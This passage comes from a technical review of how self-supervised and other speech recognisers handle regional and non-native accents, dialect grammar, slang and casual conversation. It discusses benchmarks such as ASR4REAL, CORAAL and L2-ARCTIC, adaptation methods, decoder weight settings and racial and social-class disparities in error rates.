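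Accents also differ in stress and rhythm, which affect whole words. Most native speakers of English shorten unstressed syllables, so "banana" has one full vowel and two weak ones. Native speakers of Spanish or Hindi often give English syllables more equal length, which turns weak vowels into full ones and changes the timing. An experiment with synthetic speech by Sanabria and colleagues suggests that timing affects wav2vec 2.0, although they did not test accents.

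In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) tested a recogniser on people from two parts of Appalachia, Eastern Tennessee and Central Pennsylvania, reading aloud. It identified the Tennessee speakers' vowels less accurately. Lai and colleagues matched each misrecognised sound with the sound the speaker intended, and attributed 50.2% of the errors on Southern speech to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes in how people in the American South pronounce vowels.

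In one of these changes, the vowel in "right" loses its glide. Most Americans start this vowel near "ah" and end near "ee". In Southern Appalachian speech it can stay at "ah" throughout, even before consonants like "t", which is distinctive of the region. In a CTC model, the error could develop as follows:

1. The speaker says "turn right", with a vowel that lasts about 200 milliseconds, or ten slices of audio. The later slices would normally move towards "ee", but here all ten resemble "ah".
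2. The Transformer represents these slices much as it represents the vowel in an American "rot".
3. Fine-tuning has taught the output layer that a steady "ah" between "r" and "t" is usually written "o", so "rot" gets a higher score than "right".
4. A language model may rescue the word, because "turn right" is far more common than "turn rot". It can't help much when both words fit the sentence.

Lai and colleagues apparently tested an older recogniser with a separate acoustic model, not a self-supervised one. In the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* series, Lai describes a spot-check suggesting that the errors persist in a newer end-to-end system. Lai also examined interviews with the same speakers. Even those who described adjusting or suppressing their accent were still misrecognised, largely because of vowel shifts, so asking users to speak "more clearly" may not help much.

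*The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* used DARLA, an automatic transcription tool for linguists, and found a word error rate of 59.5% for Southern speakers from the Appalachian region and 47.2% for Midland speakers. Because DARLA got almost half the words wrong even for Midland speakers, these figures are weak evidence of how large the gap between accents would be in a modern system.

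HuBERT's sound groups show the same kind of shift. *Unsupervised Accent Adaptation through Masked Language Model Correction* (Poncelet and Van hamme, 2023) examines an accented recording of the words "where is". HuBERT's clustering program put four slices of the first vowel in group 181, which usually corresponds to the vowel in "but". A model that had learned typical American sequences of groups moved two of those slices to group 264, the vowel in "bed", and the other two to a group for "w". HuBERT's training target for this speaker therefore contains the accent.

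Recognition errors on accented speech are fairly predictable. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023) found that a recogniser made consistent mistakes across second-language speakers with similar varieties of English. Testing a few speakers of an accent can therefore reveal many of the sounds a recogniser will get wrong, although estimating an error rate requires more speakers.

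Many errors are more complicated than a single swapped sound. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) counted how often the wrong word differed from the right one by a single sound, such as "cot" for "caught". Without a language model, this was true of only 1,006 of the 12,734 errors on the target words (7.9%).

### Accented speech in ASR4REAL

Riviere and colleagues built ASR4REAL to find weaknesses that LibriSpeech does not reveal. They tested ten existing systems without further training: four versions of wav2vec 2.0, five models trained only on transcribed speech, and a commercial service from Google. Each open model used the language model and settings that its developers recommended. For wav2vec 2.0, that language model was built from LibriSpeech text.

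Three of the test sets used by Riviere and colleagues contain accented English. In the part of ALLSSTAR they used, native and non-native speakers read the same text, so differences between speakers can't come from vocabulary or grammar. NISP contains English read by speakers of five Indian languages. The third set, from the VoxPopuli collection of European Parliament recordings, covers 23 accents and consists of partly rehearsed speeches with some improvisation and hesitation. The parliament's data doesn't record speakers' first languages, so the researchers chose speakers with exactly one language besides English and assumed it was their first.

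The study reports the median of the speakers' word error rates, which stops a few very bad recordings from dominating the result. It also reports the 90th percentile, the rate that the worst tenth of speakers exceed.

The largest wav2vec 2.0 model, with 60,000 hours of pretraining and 960 hours of fine-tuning, had a median error rate of 7.92% on ALLSSTAR. Medians for individual accent groups ranged from 5.24% to 19.4%, and a tenth of speakers had error rates above 20%. All ten systems did best on native speakers and did poorly on non-native speakers from Asian countries. Because everyone read the same text, the gap between groups is good evidence that pronunciation was a major cause of the errors, although reading fluency and recording quality could also differ between groups.

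On the VoxPopuli speeches, the same model's median was 20.4%, but the accent groups were closer together, from 17.9% to 27.7%. The speeches differ from ALLSSTAR in vocabulary, style and recording conditions as well as accent, so the rise from 7.92% to 20.4% does not isolate the effect of accent. ASR4REAL's conversational recordings were harder still, but they also include dialect and casual style.

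| System | LibriSpeech test-clean | LibriSpeech test-other | ALLSSTAR | NISP | Accented VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours pretraining, 960 fine-tuning | 2.52% | 5.77% | 6.90% | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 60,000 hours pretraining, 100 fine-tuning | 2.48% | 5.05% | 7.34% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 60,000 hours pretraining, 960 fine-tuning | 2.15% | 4.35% | 7.92% | 19.8% | 20.4% |
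| RASR big, supervised, 4,500 hours | 3.20% | 6.40% | 6.45% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Google service | 6.90% | 13.4% | 8.18% | 14.2% | 16.0% |

The three wav2vec 2.0 models rank in the opposite order on accented speech from their order on LibriSpeech. The model with only 960 hours of pretraining was the worst on LibriSpeech but the best on all three accented sets. Google's service made about three times as many errors as the largest wav2vec 2.0 model on LibriSpeech but fewer on NISP and VoxPopuli.

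### Why 960 hours of pretraining did better than 60,000

Riviere and colleagues don't explain this reversal. The decoder settings may have suited one model better than another. When they tuned the settings on the test data itself for the version with 100 hours of fine-tuning, its ALLSSTAR median fell from 7.34% to 6.73%, slightly below the 6.90% of the model with less pretraining, whose settings they did not tune. On VoxPopuli, tuning brought the two almost level. Differences this small therefore mean little. Decoder settings are less likely to explain the much larger gap on NISP, 15.4% against 18.9%.

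Alternatively, the models with more training may have become too specialised. The 60,000 hours are also audiobooks read by LibriVox volunteers, so they add more of the same style of speech. Fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks instead of 100 had a similar effect, lowering the error rate on LibriSpeech test-other from 5.05% to 4.35% but raising it on all three accented sets. This is consistent with the models getting better at audiobooks at the expense of other speech, but each row of the table is for a single trained model, and a second training run could give somewhat different results.

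Self-supervised pretraining did not harm recognition of accented speech in general. A supervised Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained on the same 960 transcribed hours, had a median of 10.4% on ALLSSTAR. The wav2vec 2.0 model with 960 hours of pretraining had a median of 6.90%, although it was also somewhat larger. It is useful to compare several versions of a model on accented recordings before choosing one, because a team that chose by LibriSpeech score would have picked the worst of the three for these speakers.

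### More audio and more varied audio

More varied audio might help even if more hours of audiobooks don't. In *Accented Speech Recognition*, Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared pretraining on Libri-Light, the same 60,000-hour audiobook collection, with pretraining on untranscribed YouTube audio. They used the wav2vec 2.0 method with a Conformer network and a transducer, which chooses each output symbol based partly on the text so far. They trained every version on the same 5,000 hours of transcribed speech from several sources.

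They tested on CORAAL conversations from three places and on GMU Accent, 18 hours of English from native speakers of about 200 languages:

| Test set | No pretraining | Libri-Light | YouTube | YouTube, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAAL, Atlanta | 17.5% | 16.8% | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| CORAAL, Washington | 16.6% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| CORAAL, Princeville | 24.7% | 22.0% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
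| GMU Accent | 8.2% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.0% |

For non-native accents, Libri-Light audiobooks reduced the error rate by about a third, and YouTube reduced it by another eighth. The African American speakers in Atlanta and Washington gained little or nothing from audiobooks but clearly benefited from YouTube, probably because YouTube contains a lot of spontaneous speech from many kinds of speakers, while Libri-Light contains only reading.

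The comparison doesn't fully separate variety from amount. The YouTube collection in another experiment from the same study contained a million hours, about 17 times as much as Libri-Light. If it was that large here too, some of YouTube's advantage could come from its size. ASR4REAL suggests that size alone is not enough, since going from 960 to 60,000 hours of audiobooks gave no improvement on accented speech. The fixed-size experiments in *Robust wav2vec 2.0* also suggest that matching audio helps more than extra hours of other audio. None of these studies kept the number of hours constant and changed only the accents, which would settle the question.

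Aksënova and colleagues also took a model pretrained on a million hours of YouTube audio, added about 100,000 hours of synthetic speech, and fine-tuned it on about 1,000 transcribed hours. The error rate fell from 12.8% to 12.1% in Atlanta and from 16.5% to 15.8% in Washington, but rose from 23.0% to 23.4% in Princeville, where speakers use the widest range of dialect features. The text-to-speech system was trained on audiobook readers, so its output added new words but not the pronunciations the model lacked.

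### Fine-tuning on accented speech

The most direct remedy is to collect and transcribe accented speech. Aksënova and colleagues added about 45 hours of it from several public sources to their fine-tuning data. The word error rate on accented recordings fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the rate on a control set of short voice queries stayed at 6.7%. A product team can collect 45 hours in a few weeks, but it needs speakers of every important accent and transcribers who understand them.

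### Accent adapters

A team can continue HuBERT's self-supervised training on untranscribed recordings of an accent. Bhatia, Sinha and colleagues (2023) did this in *Don't Stop Self-Supervision* for Indian, Scottish, German and Chinese accents, with about 30 hours of audio for each except Scottish, which had only 6.6. The HuBERT model they started from had word error rates of 2.3% and 4.6% on the two LibriSpeech test sets, but 24.8% on Indian speakers and 52.0% on Scottish speakers in Common Voice.

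They adapted the model in two ways. The first updates all 317 million of its parameters. The second leaves them alone and inserts a small network called an adapter after each of the 24 Transformer layers. If $h$ is a layer's output for one slice of audio, the adapter changes it to

$$h' = h + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

where LN rescales the values in $h$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because the adapter adds a correction to $h$, the original information still passes through. Only the adapters change during the additional pretraining.

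In the last step, Bhatia and colleagues froze the whole HuBERT encoder and trained a CTC decoder on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of transcribed speech. They used no transcripts of accented speech at any stage.

| Accent | Fewer errors with adapters | Fewer errors with the whole model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 23.9% | 27.2% |
| Scottish | 28.5% | 27.8% |
| German | 17.7% | 22.8% |
| Chinese | 20.8% | 22.7% |
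| Average | 22.7% | 25.1% |

These are relative reductions. For Indian speakers, adapters lowered the error rate from 24.8% to about 18.9%. For Scottish speakers, the error rate with adapters was still about 37%, which is too high for most uses.

Adapters mainly save storage. Each set has about 16% as many parameters as HuBERT, or roughly 50 million. Supporting four accents takes about 520 million parameters with adapters and nearly 1.3 billion with four complete models. Adapters half the size reduced errors on Indian speech by 19.8%, and doubling the size barely reduced them further.

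The headline figures probably overstate how much the model learned about accents. Bhatia and colleagues trained adapters on Indian-accented speech from Common Voice, then tested them on two other sets of Indian speakers. The adapters reduced errors by 23.9% on Common Voice, but by only 12.6% on VoxForge, another public collection, and 6.7% on conversational recordings. The researchers attribute these smaller gains to the accent. If they are right, much of the original improvement came from something else the training and test recordings shared, such as microphones or the type of sentence.

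Poncelet and Van hamme used similar adapters but trained the decoder on American recordings from Common Voice. Adapters reduced the error rate on Indian speech from 25.8% to 18.0% and on American speech from 18.4% to 15.8%. Because the decoder had already learned from American speakers, the second gain probably reflects adaptation to Common Voice recordings in general rather than to an unfamiliar accent.

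Their unadapted HuBERT model had an error rate of 16.1% on Scottish speakers, compared with 52.0% in Bhatia and colleagues' work. Both sets of Scottish recordings came from Common Voice, but the test recordings differed and the decoders were trained on different transcripts. An error rate for "Scottish English" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which recordings and transcripts were used.

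Adapters can also make recognition of other speech less accurate. In a version with a LibriSpeech decoder, adapters for British speech lowered the error rate on British speakers from 19.8% to 17.9% but raised it on LibriSpeech test-clean from 6.0% to 6.5%. A product with several sets of adapters has to choose the right set for each caller, and a wrong choice could cause more errors than using no adapters.

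Poncelet and Van hamme's own contribution was to correct the training targets before the additional pretraining. They replaced unusual sound groups with the ones an American speaker would probably have produced, as in the "where is" example. This encourages the network to represent an accented vowel like its American equivalent. The error rate on British speakers fell further, from 12.5% to 11.7%, but hardly changed for the Indian accent. The method also treats American pronunciation as correct, and changing too many groups can remove details the recogniser needs.

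### Accent-specific codebooks

Prabhu and colleagues tried to make one HuBERT model handle several accents. They gave each of the five accents in the training data its own codebook of 50 learned vectors. These codebooks are separate from those in wav2vec 2.0's quantiser. At every Transformer layer, the network takes a weighted average of the vectors in the speaker's codebook, with weights that depend on the sound at that moment, and uses this average to adjust its representation of the speech. The model uses the codebooks in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

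Training requires an accent label for every recording, but users don't need to specify an accent. The decoder considers all five codebooks and keeps the candidate transcripts with the best scores. Because each codebook changes the encoder's output, the encoder has to process the recording once per codebook, which makes recognition slower or requires more computing power.

With 100 hours of transcribed Common Voice speech, codebooks lowered the word error rate from 13.1% to 11.9% on nine accents absent from training, a relative reduction that Prabhu and colleagues report as "up to 9%". Freezing HuBERT's waveform encoder and first three layers during fine-tuning, a much simpler change, achieved half of that reduction without codebooks, lowering the rate to 12.5%. On the five accents in the training data, codebooks made almost no difference, with an error rate of 5.9% with them and 6.0% without.

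It's also unclear how much the codebooks gain from training. When Prabhu and colleagues used untrained codebooks of random numbers, the results were as good as with learned vectors in the same set-up. But removing the Australian codebook at test time raised the error rate from 3.7% to 4.9% for Australians and from 9.2% to 9.9% for New Zealanders, so the system does use the codebooks. A plausible explanation is that a codebook works mostly as a label. Even random vectors indicate which accent is being processed, and the rest of the network can learn its own adjustment for each accent.

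More transcripts helped more than codebooks. An ordinary HuBERT model given about 620 hours of transcribed speech instead of 100 had an error rate of 9.5% on the nine unfamiliar accents, even though the extra speech came from the same five accents as before. Adding codebooks reduced this only to 9.2%. Codebooks are therefore unlikely to be the first remedy to try for a company that can afford to transcribe more speech.

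### Accents in recent systems

Newer systems train on far more audio than the models in ASR4REAL, but accents still affect them. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about ten hours of YouTube speech for each of six English accents, which professional annotators transcribed. They preferred recent videos, which are less likely to be in a model's training data, and chose spontaneous conversation over reading. They tested 15 systems, including commercial services, Whisper, speech models that contain large language models, and Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which began with wav2vec 2.0 pretraining.

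| Accent | Omnilingual ASR, 3 billion parameters | Whisper large-v3 | Lowest of 15 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 21.7% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| Filipino | 44.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| Singaporean | 44.2% | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Chinese | 37.1% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| Japanese | 44.2% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Scottish | 54.2% | 27.2% | 23.7% |

The best systems performed worst on Scottish accents, whose speakers are native English speakers, and best on Indian English, which is often a second language. Whether someone is a native speaker would therefore be a poor guide to which customers a product will work poorly for.

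Omnilingual ASR made about two and a half times as many errors as Whisper on average. It is the only system in the comparison with a known link to wav2vec 2.0, but it covers far more languages than Whisper and differs from it in other ways, so the result isn't a fair test of self-supervised pretraining. Tu and colleagues also didn't include a matching set of standard American or British speech. The error rates reflect natural noise and some overlapping voices in the recordings as well as the accents.

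African accents show a similar gap between benchmark scores and real use. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni et al., 2025) tested 19 systems on more than 100 accents from 11 countries. The systems included Whisper variants, Conformer models, commercial services and speech models combined with large language models, but no plain wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech and 26.5% on AfriSpeech-200, a collection of read African English. Nvidia's Conformer model Parakeet-tdt-0.6B-v2 had rates of 1.7% and 30.2% on the same two datasets.

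Vocabulary accounts for part of this increase. AfriSpeech-200 includes many clinical sentences with rare medical terms. Whisper's error rate was 73.1% on recordings full of African personal names but only 13.5% on African conversations, even though conversation usually causes more errors than read speech. Names that are rare in the training text would be difficult in any accent, but a bank or clinic in Lagos still needs to transcribe them correctly.

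Whisper's error rate also varied with the speaker's country. It was about 16% to 17% for speakers from Uganda and Kenya but about 27% for those from Nigeria and Ghana, so "African English" is too broad for a company to test as a single group.

Sahara V2, a model that the company Intron trained on diverse African English, had the lowest error rate on AfriSpeech-200, at 11.8%. This supports the case for regional training data, but Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron, which also created several of the test sets. Independent comparisons may become easier, since the Open ASR Leaderboard added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026 (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). It had previously added private recordings covering five accents.

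### Near-human accuracy on L2-ARCTIC

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) seems to contradict this picture. McGuire tested five systems on L2-ARCTIC, which contains laboratory recordings of 24 non-native English speakers with six different first languages among them. The best two, Whisper large-v3 and AssemblyAI's Universal-2, had error rates of 5.4% and 5.6% on read sentences, which McGuire describes as approaching human accuracy. Whisper is weakly supervised, while AssemblyAI pretrained Universal-2's encoder on 12.5 million hours of untranscribed audio and then trained the full model on 300,000 transcribed hours. A system with self-supervised pretraining can therefore be among the most accurate on accented speech, at least when it is then trained on a large amount of transcribed speech.

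McGuire used the match error rate, which adds the number of insertions to the denominator:

$$\text{MER} = \frac{S + D + I}{S + D + H + I}$$

Here $H$ is the number of correct words. MER can't exceed 100%, and it is close to WER when there are few insertions. With 100 words in the reference transcript, five substitutions and one insertion, WER is 6% and MER is 5.9%.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the human error rate of about 5.8% comes from other studies, which used audiobooks and telephone conversations. Nobody measured how well people transcribe these 24 speakers. McGuire also chose sentences that contained only common words, so the test was fairly easy.

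McGuire also tested four Americans reading the same 100 sentences, and this control makes the study some of the clearest evidence on the effect of accent itself. The error rate for the Americans was 0.7% across the five systems. Even Whisper made nearly eight times as many errors on the non-native speakers as on the Americans. Its error rate also varied widely among the non-native speakers, at 2.1% for Hindi speakers and 12.4% for Vietnamese speakers, though each group had only four people.

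Smaller self-supervised models do much worse on L2-ARCTIC. The HuBERT model that Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 hours of Common Voice had a word error rate of 22.6% overall and 33.7% for Vietnamese speakers. They didn't restrict the sentences to common words, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference from Whisper's 5.4%.

Nepali-accented English gives a very different result from McGuire's. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recorded 57 speakers through a website. Each person read 11 sentences chosen for their range of sounds and 10 on specific topics, then answered one question in their own words. Two Conformer models had word error rates of 46.0% and 38.3%, and two Whisper models had 55.0% and 38.2%. The models' developers report rates of 2% to 4% on LibriSpeech test-clean.

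A large Whisper model gets 38% of words wrong for Nepali speakers but only about 2% for Hindi speakers. Accent alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Nepali and Hindi are related languages. The Nepali participants recorded themselves on their own equipment, although 93% of sessions were clean or had only mild noise. They also read more specialised vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the reference transcripts for the free answers, so some of the counted errors may be mistakes in those transcripts. Dahal and Dahal describe the comparison with LibriSpeech as a rough reference, not a measurement of the accent's effect. Listening to a sample of the errors would help a company decide whether to rely on the 38% figure.

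### What the errors do to the meaning

A transcript with a low error rate can still contain serious mistakes. Harrington and colleagues analysed five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, some of them from Punjabi-speaking families. The men spoke in a quiet room, each with his own microphone. The study used CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted to produce more literal transcripts.

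Errors affected about 10% of the transcripts. A misheard phrase counted as one error even if it contained several words, so this figure is not a standard word error rate. The study had no comparison group with a standard accent, and some errors came from hesitation and casual speech, so it can't show how many were due to accent.

Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were substitutions, and 88.5% of those changed the meaning. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The system recognised "Bradford" in only 12 of 16 cases and "Leicester" in 8 of 13. It turned "Gurmukhi", the script in which Sikhs write Punjabi, into "good monkey".

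Some of these mistakes are easy to spot, but 26.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like the original words. The researchers missed several errors in their first rounds of checking, despite their phonetic training. They had started from the recogniser's output, and reading a plausible wrong word can make a listener hear it. In a pilot study they cite, fewer than half of the people checking transcripts corrected the wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good.

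## Slang, dialect and casual conversation

A speech recogniser can make mistakes on casual conversation even when the speaker's accent matches its training audio. People use slang and dialect grammar, run words together, hesitate and restart their sentences, and each of these can cause errors.

### Five kinds of difficulty

A letter-based CTC model has no fixed vocabulary, so it can write new slang such as "rizz" (charm) even if the word never appeared in its training transcripts. But it spells the word from its sound and may write "riz", which fits the sound equally well. The scoring program counts "riz" as a substitution, although a reader would probably understand it.

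Familiar words with new meanings, such as "fire" for "excellent", cause no extra difficulty for the recogniser because they sound the same as before. They can, however, cause errors in other programs that use the transcript. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, gave translation systems 100 English sentences that contained recent words or expressions. The commercial systems and GPT models translated only 34% to 47% of them correctly into Chinese. When the researchers replaced each new expression with a common word, the figure rose to between 67% and 73%. Old words with new senses tended to produce literal translations. In another test, a language model defined an "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, when it is a code that tells a bartender a customer is in danger. A recogniser could transcribe "angel shot" correctly,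 and a program that summarises customer calls could still misinterpret it.

Reduced forms such as "gonna" sound different from the full forms, so a letter-based model can tell them apart. Whether it outputs the reduced or the full form depends mostly on the fine-tuning transcripts. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) expanded all the reduced forms in their reference transcripts because the LibriSpeech transcripts they used for training contain none.

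Dialect grammar changes which words follow each other. Many speakers of African American English leave out "is" or "are" where standard English allows a contraction, as in "they walking too fast", a feature linguists call the null copula. The Transformer processes the whole recording at once, so during fine-tuning it can learn which words usually go together, even though CTC has no rule that requires an "are" where there is no sound for it. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a finding that wav2vec 2.0, despite having no separate language model, relies more on the predictability of the text than a hybrid recogniser does. Unfamiliar grammar can therefore cause errors even with the simplest decoder.

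People hesitate and restart in conversation, leaving fillers and word fragments that are rare in audiobooks. If someone says "I wa- I went", a CTC model may write "wa", which might accurately record the sound and still count as an error. *You don't understand me!* (Cumbal, Moell and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish conversations, left fillers out of its reference transcripts and wrote fragments as complete words.

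### Decoding with a language model

A separate language model can correct spellings by ear, but it can also remove slang that the network recognised correctly. The decoder gives each candidate transcript $Y$ of a recording $X$ a score:

$$\text{score}(Y) = \log P_{\text{CTC}}(Y \mid X) + w_1 \log P_{\text{LM}}(Y) + w_2 |Y|$$

The first two terms are the scores for the audio and the word sequence, and $w_1$ sets how much the word sequence counts. In the third term, $|Y|$ is the number of words. Every extra word lowers the language model's probability, so without this term the decoder would favour transcripts with too few words. If $w_2$ is too high, the decoder adds words that nobody said.

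Suppose a speaker says "she gave me the ick", where "the ick" is a sudden feeling of disgust. The values $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 1$ are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Audio log-probability | Language-model log-probability | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she gave me the ick | −2 | −24 | 5 | −2 − 19.2 + 5 = −16.2 |
| she gave me the egg | −6 | −16 | 5 | −6 − 12.8 + 5 = −13.8 |

Based on the audio alone, "ick" is about 55 times more likely than "egg". The language model, built from books, rates "egg" about 3,000 times more likely than "ick", so the decoder outputs "egg". If the language model's weight, $w_1$, were below 0.5, the decoder would output "ick". Some decoders also restrict the output to a fixed word list, so they can never output slang that is missing from the list, whatever the weights.

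Engineers usually choose $w_1$ and $w_2$ by trying different values on transcribed recordings. Values that work well for audiobooks may be too high for conversation, where the language model's predictions are worse.

### Conversation in ASR4REAL

ASR4REAL, the benchmark that also covered accented speech, includes two sets of conversations, CORAAL and Buckeye (from Ohio). The table gives the median word error rate across speakers. The last two columns compare two groups of CORAAL speakers, divided by social class.

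| System | Buckeye | CORAAL | CORAAL, higher class group | CORAAL, lower class group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours pretraining, 960 fine-tuning | 33.6% | 78.1% | 37.8% | 96.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 60,000 hours pretraining, 100 fine-tuning | 34.6% | 109% | 40.3% | 104% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 60,000 hours pretraining, 960 fine-tuning | 34.5% | 81.4% | 43.9% | 108% |
| RASR big, supervised, 4,500 hours | 27.4% | 36.7% | 25.2% | 43.9% |
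| Google service | 21.9% | 58.1% | 29.1% | 49.7% |

The wav2vec 2.0 model with the most training had an error rate 16 times as high on Buckeye as on LibriSpeech test-clean. Google's service had the highest error rate of the ten systems on LibriSpeech and the lowest on Buckeye.

Riviere and colleagues then tested how much of this came from the language model. They ran each of two systems without a language model, with one at the developers' default settings, and with one at the best settings they could find on the test data.

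| System and test set | No language model | Default settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (100 hours fine-tuning), audiobook text, Buckeye | 32.6% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (100 hours fine-tuning), audiobook text, CORAAL | 55.6% | 109% | 52.2% |
| RASR big, web text, Buckeye | 24.9% | 27.4% | 22.6% |
| RASR big, web text, CORAAL | 33.5% | 36.7% | 31.8% |

In all four cases, the default settings produced more errors than using no language model. On CORAAL, the same audiobook language model gave an error rate of 109% with one pair of weights and 52.2% with another, so the settings caused most of the extra errors. Even the best settings reduced errors by only 5% to 9% compared with no language model. A real product would probably gain less, because its engineers can't tune the weights on future calls. A team that uses wav2vec 2.0 on conversations should therefore start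 without a language model and add one only if it lowers the error rate on the team's own recordings.

### Why the CORAAL figures are so high

The 81.4% and 109% probably exaggerate how badly wav2vec 2.0 performs on these conversations. For three of the ten systems, including two wav2vec 2.0 models, the 90th-percentile word error rate across CORAAL speakers was infinite. Riviere and colleagues don't explain this, but a word error rate is infinite only when the reference transcript has no words and the model outputs some. Every interviewee speaks at some point, so it is likely that the researchers averaged the error rates of short segments and that some segments contained only laughter or other wordless sounds.

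Averaging this way gives a one-word answer as much weight as a long story, so two extra words after a "yeah" can sharply raise a speaker's average error rate. CORAAL has many short segments because its transcribers start a new one at pauses of only 60 to 70 milliseconds, according to Mojarad and Tang.

Short utterances are also harder to recognise, since they give the network less context. Cumbal and colleagues tested a Swedish wav2vec 2.0 model on conversations with native speakers and found a word error rate of 82% for utterances of up to four words, 51% for five to ten words and 46% for longer ones. The commercial services in the same study often returned nothing for short utterances, which is a problem for voice menus that need one-word answers such as "yes".

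Two later studies gave wav2vec 2.0 longer stretches of CORAAL and used no language model. Mojarad and Tang transcribed chunks of at least 30 seconds and found a word error rate of 42.1% on the utterances they selected. Chang and colleagues used segments that averaged about 16 seconds and found 52.8%. The models and selections differ, so the exact effect of segment length is unknown. Still, an error rate of 40% to 55% is a better guide to how well wav2vec 2.0 transcribes this kind of speech than 81% or 109%.

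### Social class

All ten systems in ASR4REAL made more errors on the lower class group. Runaway insertions can't fully explain this gap, because it is also large for RASR big, whose 90th percentile on CORAAL was only 51.2%. Dialect may explain part of it, since Mojarad and Tang note that the null copula tends to be more common among speakers from lower social classes.

The age of the recordings is another possible cause of the class difference. CORAAL records social class for only three of its eight collections, and one of these, from Detroit, was added in 2023, after ASR4REAL appeared. ASR4REAL's class comparison must therefore rest on the other two, both from Washington, DC, one recorded in 1968–1969 and the other in 2015–2017. If more of the lower class group came from the 1960s tapes, poor sound would add to its error rate. ASR4REAL shows that the systems worked less well for some of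 these speakers, but it does not report the two periods separately, so its results do not show how much of the difference comes from the way they speak.

### Racial disparities since 2020

In the best-known study of this problem, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial services on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* adds that the services got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of samples from white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it mainly to how the services processed sound, not to vocabulary or grammar.

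These figures are for services from 2020 and are now out of date. The recordings of Black speakers came from CORAAL and those of white speakers from Voices of California, so differences in recording could explain some of the gap.

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with self-supervised models. They froze each pretrained network, trained a recogniser on top of it with 100 hours of LibriSpeech, and tested the recogniser on CORAAL and on interviews with young white speakers of mainstream American English. They matched the two sets by age, gender and clip length.

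| Pretrained network | LibriSpeech test-clean | Mainstream interviews | CORAAL interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.8% | 37.2% | 52.8% |
| HuBERT | 4.0% | 29.8% | 43.7% |
| WavLM | 3.4% | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| XLS-R | 6.8% | 39.0% | 52.7% |
| None | 18.2% | 65.3% | 74.8% |

Wav2vec 2.0's error rate rose by 31 percentage points from audiobooks to mainstream conversation, and by another 16 from mainstream conversation to CORAAL. Casual conversation was therefore a larger problem than dialect. On average, pretraining reduced errors by 51% on the mainstream interviews and by 41% on CORAAL, which widened the relative gap between the two groups.

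Sound quality may again explain part of the difference. The mainstream speakers sat in a sound-treated booth, and their recordings scored 3.00 out of 5 on an automatic measure of speech quality, compared with 2.29 for CORAAL. Comparisons within CORAAL provide better evidence for the effect of dialect. On 150 utterances that Koenecke and colleagues had annotated by hand, error rates rose with the share of words that showed dialect features (correlations of 0.44 to 0.61 for the four pretrained networks).

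Many of the errors were words spelled as they sounded. Together, the four networks transcribed "it's" as "is" 461 times, "and" as "an" 207 times and "that" as "dat" 69 times. CORAAL's transcribers use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation, so "dat" counts as a mistake even when the speaker said "dat".

Mojarad and Tang used 10,036 CORAAL utterances to measure how two dialect features separately affected five systems. The features were the null copula (a missing "is" or "are") and the shortening of final consonant groups ("tes" for "test"). For wav2vec 2.0 large, the error rate was 13.0 percentage points higher in utterances with a null copula than in utterances that included the verb. Shortened consonant groups added only 1.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the analysis, because they mostly affected a single word. When an utterance contained both features, their effects appeared simply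 to add up.

Mojarad and Tang did not examine what each system wrote where "is" or "are" was missing, so the 13-point difference does not show that the model inserted "are". They also compared different utterances, and among those containing a word that ends in a consonant cluster, the effect of a missing "is" or "are" was only 5.1 points. But the error rate rose in all five systems, including a small version of Whisper. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model made fewer errors overall than the smaller one, but a missing "is" or "are" raised its error rate by at least as much.

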